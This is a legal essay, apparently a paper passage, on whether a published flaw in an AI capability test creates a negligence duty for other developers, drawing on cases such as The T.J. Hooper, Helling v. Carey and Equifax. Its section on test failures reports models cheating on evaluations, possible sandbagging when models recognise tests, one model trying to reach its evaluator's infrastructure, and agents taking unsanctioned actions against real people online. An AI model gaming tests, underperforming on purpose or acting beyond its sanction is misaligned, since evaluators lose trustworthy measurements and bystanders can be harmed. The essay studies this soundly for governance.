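# When a published flaw in AI capability testing becomes a legal duty for every developer

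## How capability tests fail and how negligence law works

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, especially abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a weapon. Developers, the companies that train general-purpose models, run these tests before releasing a model to help them decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. The tests are new, and many contain mistakes. Sometimes a developer, an outside evaluator or an academic publishes evidence that a widely used test is unreliable while other developers still rely on it.

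Tort law largely determines whether those other developers must then do something, and how soon. It is the mostly judge-made law under which people who suffer harm can sue whoever caused it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ramakrishnan expects it to be the main way frontier AI is governed in the United States until lawmakers regulate AI more firmly.

### From a test score to a release decision

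Suppose an evaluator tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks with a capture-the-flag exercise, a format borrowed from contests among human hackers. The evaluator sets up an isolated virtual machine running a web server with a security hole, hides a string of characters (the flag) on it, and gives the model a command line, some hacking tools and an instruction to retrieve the string. A program checks whether the model's answer matches. The model solves 18 of 40 such tasks, so it scores 45%.

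The developer needs a threshold to compare with its score of 45% before it can draw a conclusion. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluator METR, lists twelve companies with safety policies and reports that most such policies describe levels of dangerous ability for comparison with test results. These levels are defined in words. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber, for example, covers a model that automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or that automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities of operational value. Somebody therefore has to judge which score matches the description, and a prudent developer leaves a margin. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for "alert thresholds", set low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose the imagined developer sets its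 alert threshold at 24 tasks out of 40.

If the model solves 18 tasks, it triggers no alert. Under a policy like Google's, a model assessed as below every capability level counts as an acceptable risk for deployment and needs no further safeguards. If it solves 27, staff would look more closely, and if they concluded that it had reached the level, the company would have to add safeguards before deploying it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. The safeguard might be a classifier, a program that detects requests of a certain kind. Anthropic fitted its Fable 5 model with classifiers that detect cyber use and hand the work to an older, weaker model, so on cyber tasks Fable 5 performs about as well as the older one.

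Real decisions are less mechanical than this. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, advises developers to base a threshold decision on several evaluations and other evidence, because one test will rarely settle it. This matters legally because a fault in one test out of ten may not change the decision.

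### How a test can mislead

An evaluation flaw is a fault in the test, rather than in the model, that makes the result misleading. Such faults are easy to introduce because benchmark scores mix the ability being tested with artefacts of the test environment, as *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out. The direction of the error matters a great deal in law. If a test makes a model look weaker than it is, the developer may release a dangerous model without safeguards. If a test makes a model look stronger than it is, the developer loses time and money, and the public perhaps loses a useful tool, but it's much harder to identify anyone who was injured.

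The simplest way to miss an ability is to do too little to bring it out. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and it includes writing better prompts, supplying tools and allowing more attempts. The model that solved 18 tasks with a bare command line might solve 27 with a good set of tools, and would then cross the alert line without having changed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR showing that, on certain tasks, differences in elicitation changed results much more than differences between model versions did. Google accepts that outsiders may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the developer put into assessing the risk. Under-elicitation is an awkward flaw to base a legal duty on, because almost any test under-elicits a little and no industry standard sets how much elicitation is enough.

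A grader can also hide ability by rejecting right answers. If the checking program in the imagined test accepts the flag only in lower case, and the instructions don't mention this, some successful break-ins will count as failures. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a popular coding benchmark were broken, and overly strict grading was one of the faults.

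Other faults inflate the score. If walkthroughs of the 40 tasks were in the model's training data, the model may be reproducing a break-in that it couldn't have worked out. Evaluators call this contamination, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents it in coding tests as well. The grader may also accept a shortcut. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for cases where a model exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how the evaluators had built it. In at least 4.8% of the records on one cyber benchmark, models passed by crashing the target server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. On the two other benchmarks they examined, the rates were well under 1%.

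An evaluator might tolerate those rates, but the problem is worse in newer models. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* defines the term as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual practice, and got about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Cheating can therefore make a model look more or less capable than it is, depending on how the evaluator scores it. Even counting it as failure can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly.

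Models that recognise tests are another case where scores could be too low or too high. A model that knows it is being tested could deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging, or use the knowledge to cheat. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell transcripts of AI tests from transcripts of real use. It measured the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest did best. The study didn't measure whether models act on this ability. As of January 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen models underperform when prompted to but had no evidence of their doing so spontaneously, according to the law firm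 CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). A paper showing that models recognise a certain test is therefore evidence of a possible flaw, but a fairly weak basis for saying that any particular score is wrong.

The test environment can also distort the score. If the virtual machine in the imagined test has an open internet connection, the model can look up the answers, and the score is too high. If a misconfiguration makes the flag unreachable, the score is too low. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes one such accident, in which the model responded by trying to reach the institute's own evaluation infrastructure. Poor isolation can also make the test itself dangerous. In one such case, disclosed in AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 test runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations over the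 live internet. A test like that could injure someone even if nobody decided to release the model.

Even an inflated score can lead a developer to skip a needed assessment. Google decides whether a new version of a model needs a fresh assessment partly by looking at changes in benchmark performance. If contamination had inflated the old version's score, the new version's improvement would look smaller than it was.

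### What an injured person has to prove

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. A plaintiff has to prove a duty, a breach of it, causation and damage. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* divides causation into factual and proximate causation. Suppose the developer released the imagined model without safeguards because of its 45% result, and a criminal then used it to lock a hospital's records.

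The duty is the easier part to establish, at least in principle. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably endanger, even without a contract, so the hospital needn't have been the developer's customer. Some courts may still refuse to hear a claim over a third party's misuse, as some have in suits against gun manufacturers.

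Breach means that the developer fell short of reasonable care. Courts look at statutes, expert opinion and custom, meaning what the industry does. Van der Merwe and colleagues call failure to follow industry safety practices strong evidence of negligence. But when a flaw has only just become known, custom may favour the defendant, because other developers are still running the same test.

To prove factual causation, the hospital must show that the attack would not have happened, or would have done less harm, if the developer had taken proper care. It must also prove proximate causation, which means that the harm was a foreseeable enough result of the carelessness that it is fair to make the developer pay. Negligence also requires actual damage, so a developer that ignores a broken test owes no compensation if no harm results.

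A common way to think about breach is to compare the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Skipping the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. American lawyers call this the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand, who set it out in 1947. Strictly, P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

Some invented figures will show how a published flaw enters the calculation. Say that rerunning the cyber evaluation properly costs $400,000 in staff, computing and delay (B) and that a serious attack would do $500 million of damage (L). P is then the product of three chances:

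- the chance that the flawed test put the model on the wrong side of the threshold;
- the chance, if so, of an attack that the missing safeguards would have stopped, say 2%;
- the chance that a retest catches the error, say 80%.

Before anyone publishes the flaw, the developer has no particular reason to doubt the test and might put the first chance at 1%. P is then 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.00016, and P × L is $80,000. That is less than the cost of the retest, so not retesting is reasonable. After a convincing paper appears, a careful reader would put the first chance at 20%. P rises to 0.0032 and P × L to $1.6 million, four times the cost of the retest. The paper changes how far a careful developer should trust the old result, while the cost of the retest and the harm from an attack stay the same.

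Suppose a second developer ran the same test as one of ten, and the other nine all agreed with it. This developer's chance of a wrong classification might be 2% even after the paper, which makes P × L $160,000, so the paper doesn't oblige it to retest. Juries seldom see calculations like these, and nobody has a trustworthy figure for the likelihood of an AI-assisted attack. The arithmetic is still useful because it suggests that a developer's duty depends on how heavily it relied on the test, which a uniform rule would ignore.

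All this assumes that the developer has read the paper. Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge, which is what a defendant knew, from constructive knowledge, which is what the law treats a defendant as knowing because a reasonable one would have found it out. If the head of testing discussed the paper with colleagues, the developer had actual knowledge. If nobody there opened it but any competent testing team would have, the developer had constructive knowledge. Constructive knowledge raises most of the difficulty, and it is closely related to the state-of-the-art defence, the argument that nobody could have discovered or avoided the danger with the knowledge and methods of the time.

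Negligence concerns conduct, while product liability concerns defects in something sold. Product liability mixes strict rules, under which a careful manufacturer can still have to pay, with rules much closer to negligence, and the mixture varies between US states. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law in 2024 on whether software counts as a product; the most common answer was that it doesn't, unless it forms part of a physical one. A flawed evaluation fits negligence better in any case, because it is part of the developer's conduct before release rather than something the developer sells to the hospital. Negligence also extends to models that a company uses only internally, whereas Ramakrishnan counts such use among the limits on product liability's scope.

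Developers also have duties to regulators. OpenAI (2026) says its governance framework shows how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A regulator can act on a breach of such rules before anyone is hurt, and any penalty goes to the state, whereas a negligence claim requires an injury and compensates the victim. However, courts often treat breaking a statute as strong evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to protect people from the harm that occurred.

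### One publication, many developers

One party publishes evidence that a capability evaluation is flawed. No court has ruled on the flaw, no regulator has issued a notice, and the industry has not agreed on a response. Does the publication alone change what reasonable care requires of every other developer, so that any developer that carries on as before is in breach from that day? "Every other developer" includes companies that relied on that test to release a model, companies that ran a variant built from the same tasks, and companies that never used it. "Duty" is a loose word here, because developers already owe a general duty of care and the dispute is over what that duty requires once the flaw is public.

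The duty could require a developer to learn of the flaw. Reading one paper takes little effort, so on the B, P and L comparison this looks like the easiest obligation to justify. The true burden is keeping up with a large literature and telling sound criticisms from unsound ones, which a large company can do more easily than a small one. Some developers have already taken on part of this work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists external research and literature reviews among the sources for the company's risk assessments. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to argue that a reasonable developer doesn't read the research.

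A duty to retest is far more expensive, and its value depends on what the developer can still do about the result. A company that serves its model from its own computers can add a classifier the week after a bad result. A company that has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model run, has much less control. Google warns that people who have the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. For such a company, retesting after release may prevent little harm to third parties, however serious the flaw, but retesting before the next release could prevent a good deal.

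The remaining possibility is a duty to withdraw or correct a published result. It would protect people who rely on the developer's statements, such as a customer deciding what to connect the model to or another developer choosing which tests to run. Correcting a result usually takes little effort. OpenAI did something similar when it retracted its advice to adopt the coding benchmark it had found so faulty. A developer can also state its doubts when it first publishes a result. Anthropic did this when it reported that a version of its Mythos 5.1 model had scored within the range of a threshold for harmful manipulation, but that the test appeared saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished between strong models. People can rely on results that are too high as well as too low, so a duty to correct would also cover flaws that exaggerate ability, for which a duty to retest would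 seldom be worth the effort.

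## The case for a duty from the day of publication

Under the strictest rule, every other developer has a legal duty from the day a flaw is published. It must find out about the flaw, check whether its own results depend on the faulty test, and rerun the ones that do.

### Why publication might bind everyone

Suppose five developers released models on the strength of the same cyber test, and a paper then shows that its grader rejects correct answers. All five now have reason to doubt their results. If one of them retests its model and adds a classifier, a criminal can switch to one of the other four. Most of the benefit arrives only when all five act, so a rule that lets each developer choose its own moment protects the public poorly. (The same fact makes it harder to prove that any one developer's delay caused an attack.)

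Publication also removes an excuse. Before the paper, a developer can truthfully say that nobody knew about the flaw. Afterwards it can say only that it didn't look, or that it looked and wasn't persuaded, and courts have long been unsympathetic to the second excuse. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, describe the English case of Vaughan v. Menlove (1837), which law schools commonly teach as the first to use the modern reasonable-person standard. Neighbours repeatedly warned a man that his hayrick might catch fire. He believed they were wrong, but the hay caught fire and damaged nearby buildings, and the court held him liable. The neighbours had warned him in person, though, so a developer that never opened the paper has a better excuse than he had.

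Cost is another argument for the duty. In the earlier invented example, a convincing paper made a retest worth four times its price, and reading the paper costs far less than a retest.

Finally, if reasonable care means whatever competitors do, no developer is negligent until one of them acts on the flaw, and the first to act pays for the retest and perhaps a delayed release while the others go on selling. *Torts and Innovation* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2008) argues more generally that when courts use custom as the benchmark of liability, they in effect tax innovators and subsidise those who replicate conventional technology. A better evaluation is also an innovation, and a developer that adopts one early gets little credit if courts judge every developer against the slowest.

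### The tugs without radios

American lawyers who want to override an industry's habits usually begin with *The T.J. Hooper*, a shipping case that Judge Learned Hand (1932) decided for a federal appeals court. In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, towards New York. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, in fair weather. By the next afternoon a gale was blowing, and over the following two days the last barge in each tow sank with its cargo, after rescuers had taken off both crews.

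The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast a forecast every morning and evening. The morning forecast on the 8th mentioned increasing easterly winds. One northbound master heard the gist of it around noon, saw that his barometer had dropped a little, and put in to the Breakwater. Three other tows followed him. The evening forecast was worse and predicted winds "fresh to strong". The Montrose and the Hooper received neither forecast. Their masters had brought their own radio sets, "partly a toy", but the sets weren't working. The tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

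The cargo owners sued the barges, and the barges' owner sued the tugs. The trial judge found all four vessels unseaworthy. The barges had leaked and their pumps had failed. The tugs had no radio receivers, which would have brought them the warning in time, and they should have taken shelter on hearing it. The judge held each tug and its barge jointly liable for the lost coal, and held each tug liable for half the damages for the loss of its barge.

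On appeal, the tugs' owner could point out that only one line in the trade supplied its tugs with radios, while the others at most relied on their crews for them. Hand upheld the judgment anyway. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so courts must ultimately decide what care requires. He added that some precautions are so imperative that neglecting them is inexcusable even if everyone does it.

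Those much-quoted sentences go further than the case required, because Hand did not have to condemn a practice that the whole trade shared. He went on to say that there was "no custom at all" about receivers, since some tugs had them and some did not, and that in such a case the court could simply say that the operators who thought them necessary were right. The narrow holding is therefore that an operator who lacks a cheap, reliable and plainly useful device can't excuse the lack by showing that only some of its competitors use it.

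*Hooper* can therefore be read as a case about a custom that was already changing. One line had bought radios, masters elsewhere were buying their own, and on this reading Hand held the slower owners to the practice the trade was adopting. That suits anyone who thinks courts should generally defer to custom, such as the legal scholar Richard Epstein, whose *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992) covers the theory and history of custom in tort law. In *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*, he says that he still defends custom in a wide range of tort contexts. If *Hooper* is about changing custom, it does little to support binding an industry on the day a paper is published, when no competitor has yet responded to it.

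A later New York case, Trimarco v. Klein (1982), fits the same pattern. According to Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*, the plaintiff showed that shatterproof glass for bathroom enclosures had been coming into common use since at least the early 1950s, so that by 1976 a plain glass door no longer met accepted safety standards. Bulletins from safety organisations and federal publications had warned about plain glass over those years. These warnings reinforced the evidence of what the trade was doing, and the trade had more than twenty years to respond to them.

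*Hooper* supports a duty to learn of a flaw. The forecast corresponds to the published finding, and the radio to whatever arrangement a developer has for reading the research. The evening forecast didn't predict a gale, yet Hand thought it enough for a prudent master to seek shelter, so a warning can require action without describing the eventual disaster. But once the storm had broken, he treated the masters' choice to keep going as final unless they had made a plain error. By analogy, a developer would have to follow the research but would have some latitude in how it responded, which falls well short of an automatic duty to retest. The analogy also overstates the authority of a paper, because the tugs' warning came from a government weather bureau that masters already acted on, whereas anyone can publish a paper about a benchmark.

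### The court that overruled the eye doctors

The argument for a duty that binds developers before any competitor has acted needs a case in which a court overrode a practice that everyone followed. American malpractice law has one, and it also concerns testing. The medical profession had traditionally set its own standard of care, and Pearson writes in *The Role of Custom in Medical Malpractice Cases* that no court directly rejected that rule until 1974.

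Barbara Helling first saw her ophthalmologists about short sight in 1959 and went back repeatedly from 1963 with trouble they attributed to her contact lenses. In October 1968 one of them measured her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which pressure destroys the optic nerve, usually with few symptoms until the damage is irreversible. She was 32 and had lost essentially all her peripheral vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession didn't require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people that age had the disease. The doctors won at trial and on the first appeal.

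In *Helling v. Carey*, Justice Hunter (1974), writing for the Washington Supreme Court, reversed. He reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and relatively cheap, that the disease could be stopped if caught, and that the one patient in 25,000 deserved the same protection as patients over 40. Quoting *Hooper*, he held the doctors negligent as a matter of law and sent the case back only for a jury to set damages. Justice Utter agreed with the result but found it illogical to call doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He thought the court was in effect imposing strict liability, which makes a person pay without fault.

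The decision now looks medically weak, though the judges thought the question too plain to leave to a jury. Kelly and Manguno-Mire (2008), in *Helling v. Carey, Caveat Medicus*, write that pressure tests on people under 40 produce many false alarms and that the court analysed costs without expert witnesses. Ophthalmologists across the country changed their practice in response, and according to research that Kelly and Manguno-Mire cite, care became more expensive without a matching reduction in disease. Even where glaucoma is more common, a raised reading is weak evidence of it. *New perspectives on glaucoma screening* (1981) put the share of people with raised pressure who actually have glaucoma at about one in ten. Scientific American's *Turning a Blind Eye* reports that in 2005 a government-sponsored panel could make no definitive recommendation about screening. In 2022, nearly fifty years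 after the decision, the US Preventive Services Task Force still found the evidence insufficient for adults in general, a conclusion that KevinMD's *Open angle glaucoma to screen or not to screen* (2022) disputes for groups at higher risk.

The court considered the price of the test but mistakenly ignored what follows from it. The disease occurs in about one young patient in 25,000. If 2% of healthy young patients also had raised pressure (an invented figure), about 500 of them would need further examination for every patient with the disease. A judge could easily make the same mistake about evaluations by counting the few hours it takes to read one paper but not the reruns, delayed releases and unnecessary safeguards caused by treating every paper as sound.

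*Helling* has fared a little better as law. Kelly and Manguno-Mire report that other states have not followed it and that Washington's legislature passed a statute intended to overturn it. The state's supreme court later held that the statute had not fully overturned the rule, according to Brandon J. Broderick's *Helling v. Carey medical malpractice standard of care*, and the rule survives there in narrow circumstances. The principle that custom isn't conclusive has gained support. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* notes that in 2024 the American Law Institute, a body whose summaries of the law influence judges, adopted a "reasonable physician" standard that customary practice informs but doesn't determine. A court can therefore find that all developers were careless in keeping a discredited test, though *Helling* is a reason for it to hear from experts first.

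### Log4j and Equifax

Software security looks much more like the rule that supporters want. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer-protection regulator. In January 2022, after a serious flaw was found in Log4j, a widely used software library, the FTC (2022) told companies using it to "act now". Bracewell's *FTC Warns Use of "Full Legal Authority" on Companies That Ignore Log4j* quotes the agency's view that companies have "a duty to take reasonable steps to mitigate known software vulnerabilities". The FTC also threatened to pursue companies that failed to protect consumer data from similar known vulnerabilities in the future, so a company could hardly expect a separate warning for each one.

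The FTC's warning about Log4j comes close to a duty that begins with publication. Inside Privacy's *FTC warns companies to remediate the Log4j vulnerability* dates the warning to 4 January and traces the obligation to two federal statutes, the FTC Act and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The words "known" and "reasonable" in the warning leave open how quickly a company has to act. No comparable regulator has told AI developers that they must repair known flaws in their capability tests.

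The FTC used Equifax, a company that holds credit records, as its warning example. According to San Francisco's complaint against the company (San Francisco, 2017), the flaw in Apache Struts, the open-source software behind Equifax's website, was public by 7 March 2017. The software's makers released a patch at the same time. According to the FTC, Equifax's security team received a government alert on 9 March and forwarded it to more than 400 employees, telling them to patch within 48 hours, as company policy required. Within a week the company scanned its network for unpatched copies, but the wrongly configured scanner missed one. The FTC alleges that nobody checked whether the responsible staff had carried out the order, and Equifax didn't find the unpatched database until July. Intruders had access from about 13 May to 30 July and exposed the personal information of 147 million people.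 Equifax agreed to pay $700 million to settle with federal agencies and all fifty states.

The Equifax breach supports a first-day duty less than it seems to, though people often cite it to show the danger of delay. The intrusion began 67 days after the flaw's publication, so Equifax would also have broken a rule that gave companies sixty days to act. The company knew about the flaw within two days and set itself a stricter deadline than any court was likely to impose, but it failed to do properly what it had decided to do. That failure is at least as likely with AI evaluations, because a developer that reruns a flawed test with poor elicitation will get a second wrong answer and may trust it more than the first.

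The speed of attackers is a better argument for haste. Dark Reading's *FTC Opens Probe into Equifax Data Breach* quotes a security executive who saw widespread automated attacks within hours of the Struts flaw's disclosure. Publishing a software flaw makes it more dangerous because criminals read the announcement too. Publishing a flaw in a capability test helps them much less. It may suggest that a model is more capable than its developer thought, but they could discover that by using the model. The Struts announcement also came with a patch, while a paper that discredits an evaluation may offer no replacement. For both reasons, the software cases justify a shorter deadline than the AI cases do.

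### Guidance that developers may already be ignoring

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that something like this duty already binds AI developers. It starts from *Hooper*, under which courts ask what is reasonable and treat common practice only as evidence of that. It then turns to a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The framework's 2024 companion document on generative AI suggests, among many other actions, that a company devise a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Many leading developers did not appear to have such a plan. The paper concludes that, unless unpublished plans exist, many companies are already breaching at least one duty of care and would be liable for any damage that results from having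 no plan.

If Kierans and colleagues are right, publication can create an obligation without a statute, a regulator's order or an industry consensus. But a NIST suggestion is weak support for calling an omission a breach, because NIST tells companies to apply the framework as best suits their needs. Kierans and colleagues also rely on the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The passage they quote mentions the framework as an example of a forum for developing shared standards, which isn't a promise to carry out every action in a companion document. Their evidence about missing plans dates from 2024, and OpenAI's current promise not to deploy a High-level model before reducing its risks is at least part of such a plan.

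Hurwitz and Lu test this more directly by surveying reported decisions to see how courts treat technical standards. They find that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive and that noncompliance is rarely enough by itself. They expect AI standards to carry even less weight in the near future, because standard-setters are writing them before engineers have settled on norms or learned much from accidents. A plaintiff would more likely use the NIST document to support an expert witness or to show that a precaution was feasible.

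If a government agency's guidance, written with input from interested parties, can't set the standard of care, a single new paper can't either. A paper can be better evidence in a particular case, though. A jury can learn little from advice to have a halt plan about whether a particular model was safe to release. But a paper showing that a grader rejects correct answers bears directly on the score the developer relied on, and anyone with the test can check the finding.

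### Wrong papers, hindsight and small companies

Some published criticisms will themselves be wrong, and on the first day nobody has had time to find out which. The earlier figures show how much this matters. There, each percentage point of doubt about the old result made a retest worth another $80,000, so the $400,000 retest paid for itself only when the doubt exceeded 5%. Suppose a sound paper raises the doubt to 20%, an unsound one leaves it at 1%, and one paper in ten is sound. On the day a paper appears, before anyone has examined it, the average doubt is

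0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%,

which makes a retest worth $232,000. A rule that required one for every paper would waste money. The rule starts to pay when slightly more than a fifth of papers are sound, and the true proportion for AI evaluations is anyone's guess. A developer does better to have a competent person spend a few days checking whether the criticism holds and whether it affects the company's own results, and to retest if it does. Supporters of an immediate duty can defend that much even if most papers are bad.

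Hindsight is a harder problem. By the time a case reaches court, somebody has been hurt and the paper has probably proved right, so the warning will look clearer than it did among all the others that month. Hunter's opinion shows this effect when it moves from a risk of one in 25,000 to "that one person, the plaintiff in this instance". Hand was better protected because he could see what four other masters had done that same day, before anyone knew how bad the storm would be. He remarked that courts seldom get such evidence. He also discounted the testimony of the Hooper's master, who said he would have turned back, because the lawyer's question had described the forecast as a "storm warning". The equivalent for evaluations would be a record of how other developers responded to the paper at the time. No such record exists on the first day, so a court enforcing a first-day duty would lack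 its best protection against hindsight. A developer can supply part of the evidence by recording, when it reads a paper, its reasons for retesting or not.

Small developers may find the duty harder to meet. A retest may cost a company of thirty people as much as it costs Google, and the few people able to run it may be busy with the next model. Legislators can adjust for size, and Kierans and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act simplifies some requirements for smaller firms. A judge in a negligence case has to adjust for it when weighing the burden of the precaution. But a company that can't retest at once can usually take a cheaper step in the meantime, such as withdrawing the old score or lowering its alert threshold from 24 tasks to 16, so that the imagined model with 18 correct answers gets a closer look. Unless it has released the weights, it can also restrict cyber use until the new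 result arrives.

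## The case for a duty that forms as a finding gains acceptance

Under a more gradual rule, the duty grows with the evidence. When a paper first appears, a developer has to know about it and perhaps make a quick check. It must retest only once other researchers have confirmed the flaw and competent evaluators generally accept it, and it is in breach only if it hasn't retested within a reasonable time after that. Since the 1950s, English judges have decided when doctors' and employers' duties began in roughly this way, and their cases show how the approach works and how slow it can be.

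### What a second team adds

The invented figures for the cyber test show what a developer gains by waiting. There, a $400,000 retest was worthwhile once doubt about the old result passed 5%, and an unexamined paper, with a one-in-ten chance of being sound, raised it only to 2.9%. Now suppose that a second team tries to reproduce the finding, and that it succeeds 80% of the time when the flaw is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. After a success, the chance that the paper is sound is

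(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47%.

The average doubt rises to about 10%, which makes a retest worth roughly $800,000, or twice its cost. After a failed attempt, the chance that the paper is sound drops to about 2%, and a retest would waste money. Every developer in the same position can therefore use the result of one replication, which only one team has to pay for. Waiting costs little in this example. If the risk of an attack is spread evenly over a year, a month's delay loses a twelfth of the value of retesting immediately, about $19,000.

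The case for waiting depends on the size of the loss. If an attack would do $5 billion of damage instead of $500 million, even the average unexamined paper makes a retest worth $2.3 million, and a developer should retest without waiting for the finding to gain acceptance. The argument for patience is therefore good for moderate harms but poor for catastrophic ones, which many capability evaluations are meant to prevent.

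### Cracks that nobody could see

The classic English authority on judging people by the knowledge of their day is a hospital case. On 13 October 1947, two men had minor operations in Chesterfield. An anaesthetist, Dr Graham, injected a drug into each man's spine, and both were permanently paralysed from the waist down. The hospital had begun storing the drug's glass ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant, to stop germs on the glass from reaching the needle. Phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Graham knew that phenol in the spine was dangerous, and he had checked each ampoule for cracks and found none.

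In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the England and Wales Court of Appeal rejected the men's claims. Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." The first warning to British anaesthetists about invisible cracks came in a 1951 book, and the judges accepted that a competent anaesthetist in 1947 would not have appreciated the risk.

A developer that released a model in March can likewise argue that it could not have known about a paper published in June. But the injection in *Roe* was over in seconds, whereas a developer may serve a model for months. *Roe* therefore protects the decision to release the model, but gives much less protection to a developer that keeps the model running unchanged after the paper appears.

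The men's lawyer also made a stronger argument about dye. Some hospitals that stored ampoules in disinfectant dyed the liquid dark enough for a leak to show. Graham's own lawyer conceded that this would probably have revealed any dangerous leak, and Graham would only have needed to give a nurse a one-sentence instruction. But he had never heard of the practice. American publications had mentioned colouring, but the only British paper anyone could find on the storage method didn't mention deep staining. Lord Justice Somervell thought it would "obviously be wrong" to infer negligence merely because some other hospitals used the dye.

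That seems to conflict with *The T.J. Hooper*, where the court counted uneven adoption of radios against the tugs that lacked them. But every tug owner knew about storms and weather forecasts, while Graham did not know about the danger that the dye would have exposed. Partial adoption is good evidence against a laggard only if the laggard could have found out what the others were guarding against. Competitors learn nothing when a developer quietly replaces its cyber test, but they have much less excuse for keeping theirs if it publishes its reasons.

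### Keeping abreast

Swanwick J set out the usual English test in *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), and the UK Supreme Court still applied it in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). An employer may follow a general practice that has continued for a substantial time without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be clearly bad. Where knowledge is developing, the employer "must keep reasonably abreast of it and not be too slow to apply it". An employer with more than average knowledge may have to take extra precautions. Every employer must weigh the likelihood and gravity of injury against the effectiveness, expense and inconvenience of the precautions, which is much like comparing B with P × L.

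The first part of this test would help AI developers less than it helped factory owners. Few capability evaluations have been in use long enough to count as an established practice, and some have had published faults for much of the time they have been used. The duty to keep abreast fits developers better.

Mustill J applied the test in Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers (1984), where shipyard workers sued over hearing damage. Everyone had long known that loud noise caused deafness, so he had to decide when doing nothing about it became careless. He asked when a reasonable employer would have identified the problem, found a remedy, weighed it up, bought ear protectors, persuaded the workforce to wear them and put the system into effect. He rejected the years around the Second World War as too early and 1973 as too late. He also rejected 1951, when a usable protector came on to the British market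 with little notice. He settled on 1963, when the Ministry of Labour published the booklet *Noise and the Worker*, and wrote that after that "there was no excuse for ignorance".

The booklet came at the end of a long process. The danger was already well known, reasonably effective earmuffs were on sale, and a government department was addressing employers directly. A supporter of the first-day rule could cite the booklet as a case in which publication created the duty, but a new paper about a benchmark usually comes at the start of that process.

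Mustill J also warned against judging an employer by documents that lawyers have dug out for a trial. Each was once part of a "flood of print", and no employer can read every periodical or grasp the importance of everything it does read. He thought courts should be slow to blame an employer for not "ploughing a lone furrow". A developer can fairly say that it can't keep up with all AI research either. That excuse is weaker when the developer missed a paper about the test it based a release on, because a search for the test's name would have found it.

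### Twenty years of factory noise

*Baker*, a case about knitting factories in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire, is the fullest example of a court deciding when a duty began, and the judges disagreed. The courts measured noise in dB(A), decibels adjusted for the sensitivity of the human ear, averaged over an eight-hour day. Sound energy doubles with every three extra decibels, so 90 dB(A) carries about three times the energy of 85 dB(A).

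Mrs Baker started work in 1971, aged 15, and spent 18 years in noise of about 85 dB(A). The noise damaged her hearing slightly, and the trial judge valued the injury at £5,000. In its defence, her employer relied on an official Code of Practice, published in 1972, which set a limit of 90 dB(A) for an eight-hour day. The Code drew on research published in 1970, and it warned that staying within the limit would not remove all risk. From 1976, a British Standard gave employers a way to estimate how many workers would be harmed by noise below that limit. In 1982, staff at another company, Pretty Polly, wrote a memorandum estimating the risk of hearing damage after forty years as 10% at 85 dB(A) and 21% at 90 dB(A).

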